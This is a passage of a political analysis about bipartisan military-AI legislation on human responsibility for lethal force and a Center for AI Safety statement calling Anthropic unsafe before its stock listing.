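Some Republicans in Congress were willing to work with Democrats on military AI. Tom Cotton of Arkansas joined Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, on a bill that would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of the people who use it. Kelly also got language on "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force into the Senate defense bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Republicans could support that language because it puts a commander in charge, whereas many of them had seen Anthropic's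 restrictions as giving control to a company.

### Safety advocates against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the statement's main complaint was that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause development unilaterally if the risks became too great. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

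Anthropic had dropped those promises in the same month that it refused to drop its restrictions on the Pentagon. The critics had reason to ask why the company was firmer about what its customers did with AI than about what it did itself. Its defenders could say that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors carry on, but that argument also applies to the restrictions, which Anthropic kept even though the Pentagon could buy from those competitors.

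The statement is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic and the safety movement are a single network. The Center for AI Safety had taken Open Philanthropy's money and backed SB 1047, so under Sacks's theory it should have protected Anthropic. Instead it attacked the company shortly before its stock market listing, when bad publicity could be expensive.

The signers also came from different camps. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, some accelerationists, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI. An accelerationist might sign because they find Anthropic's warnings hypocritical, while a safety researcher might sign because they agree with the warnings and think Anthropic is ignoring them. Anthropic still has the personal and financial ties to effective altruism that its critics describe, but those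 ties did not win it the loyalty of the people who fear AI most.
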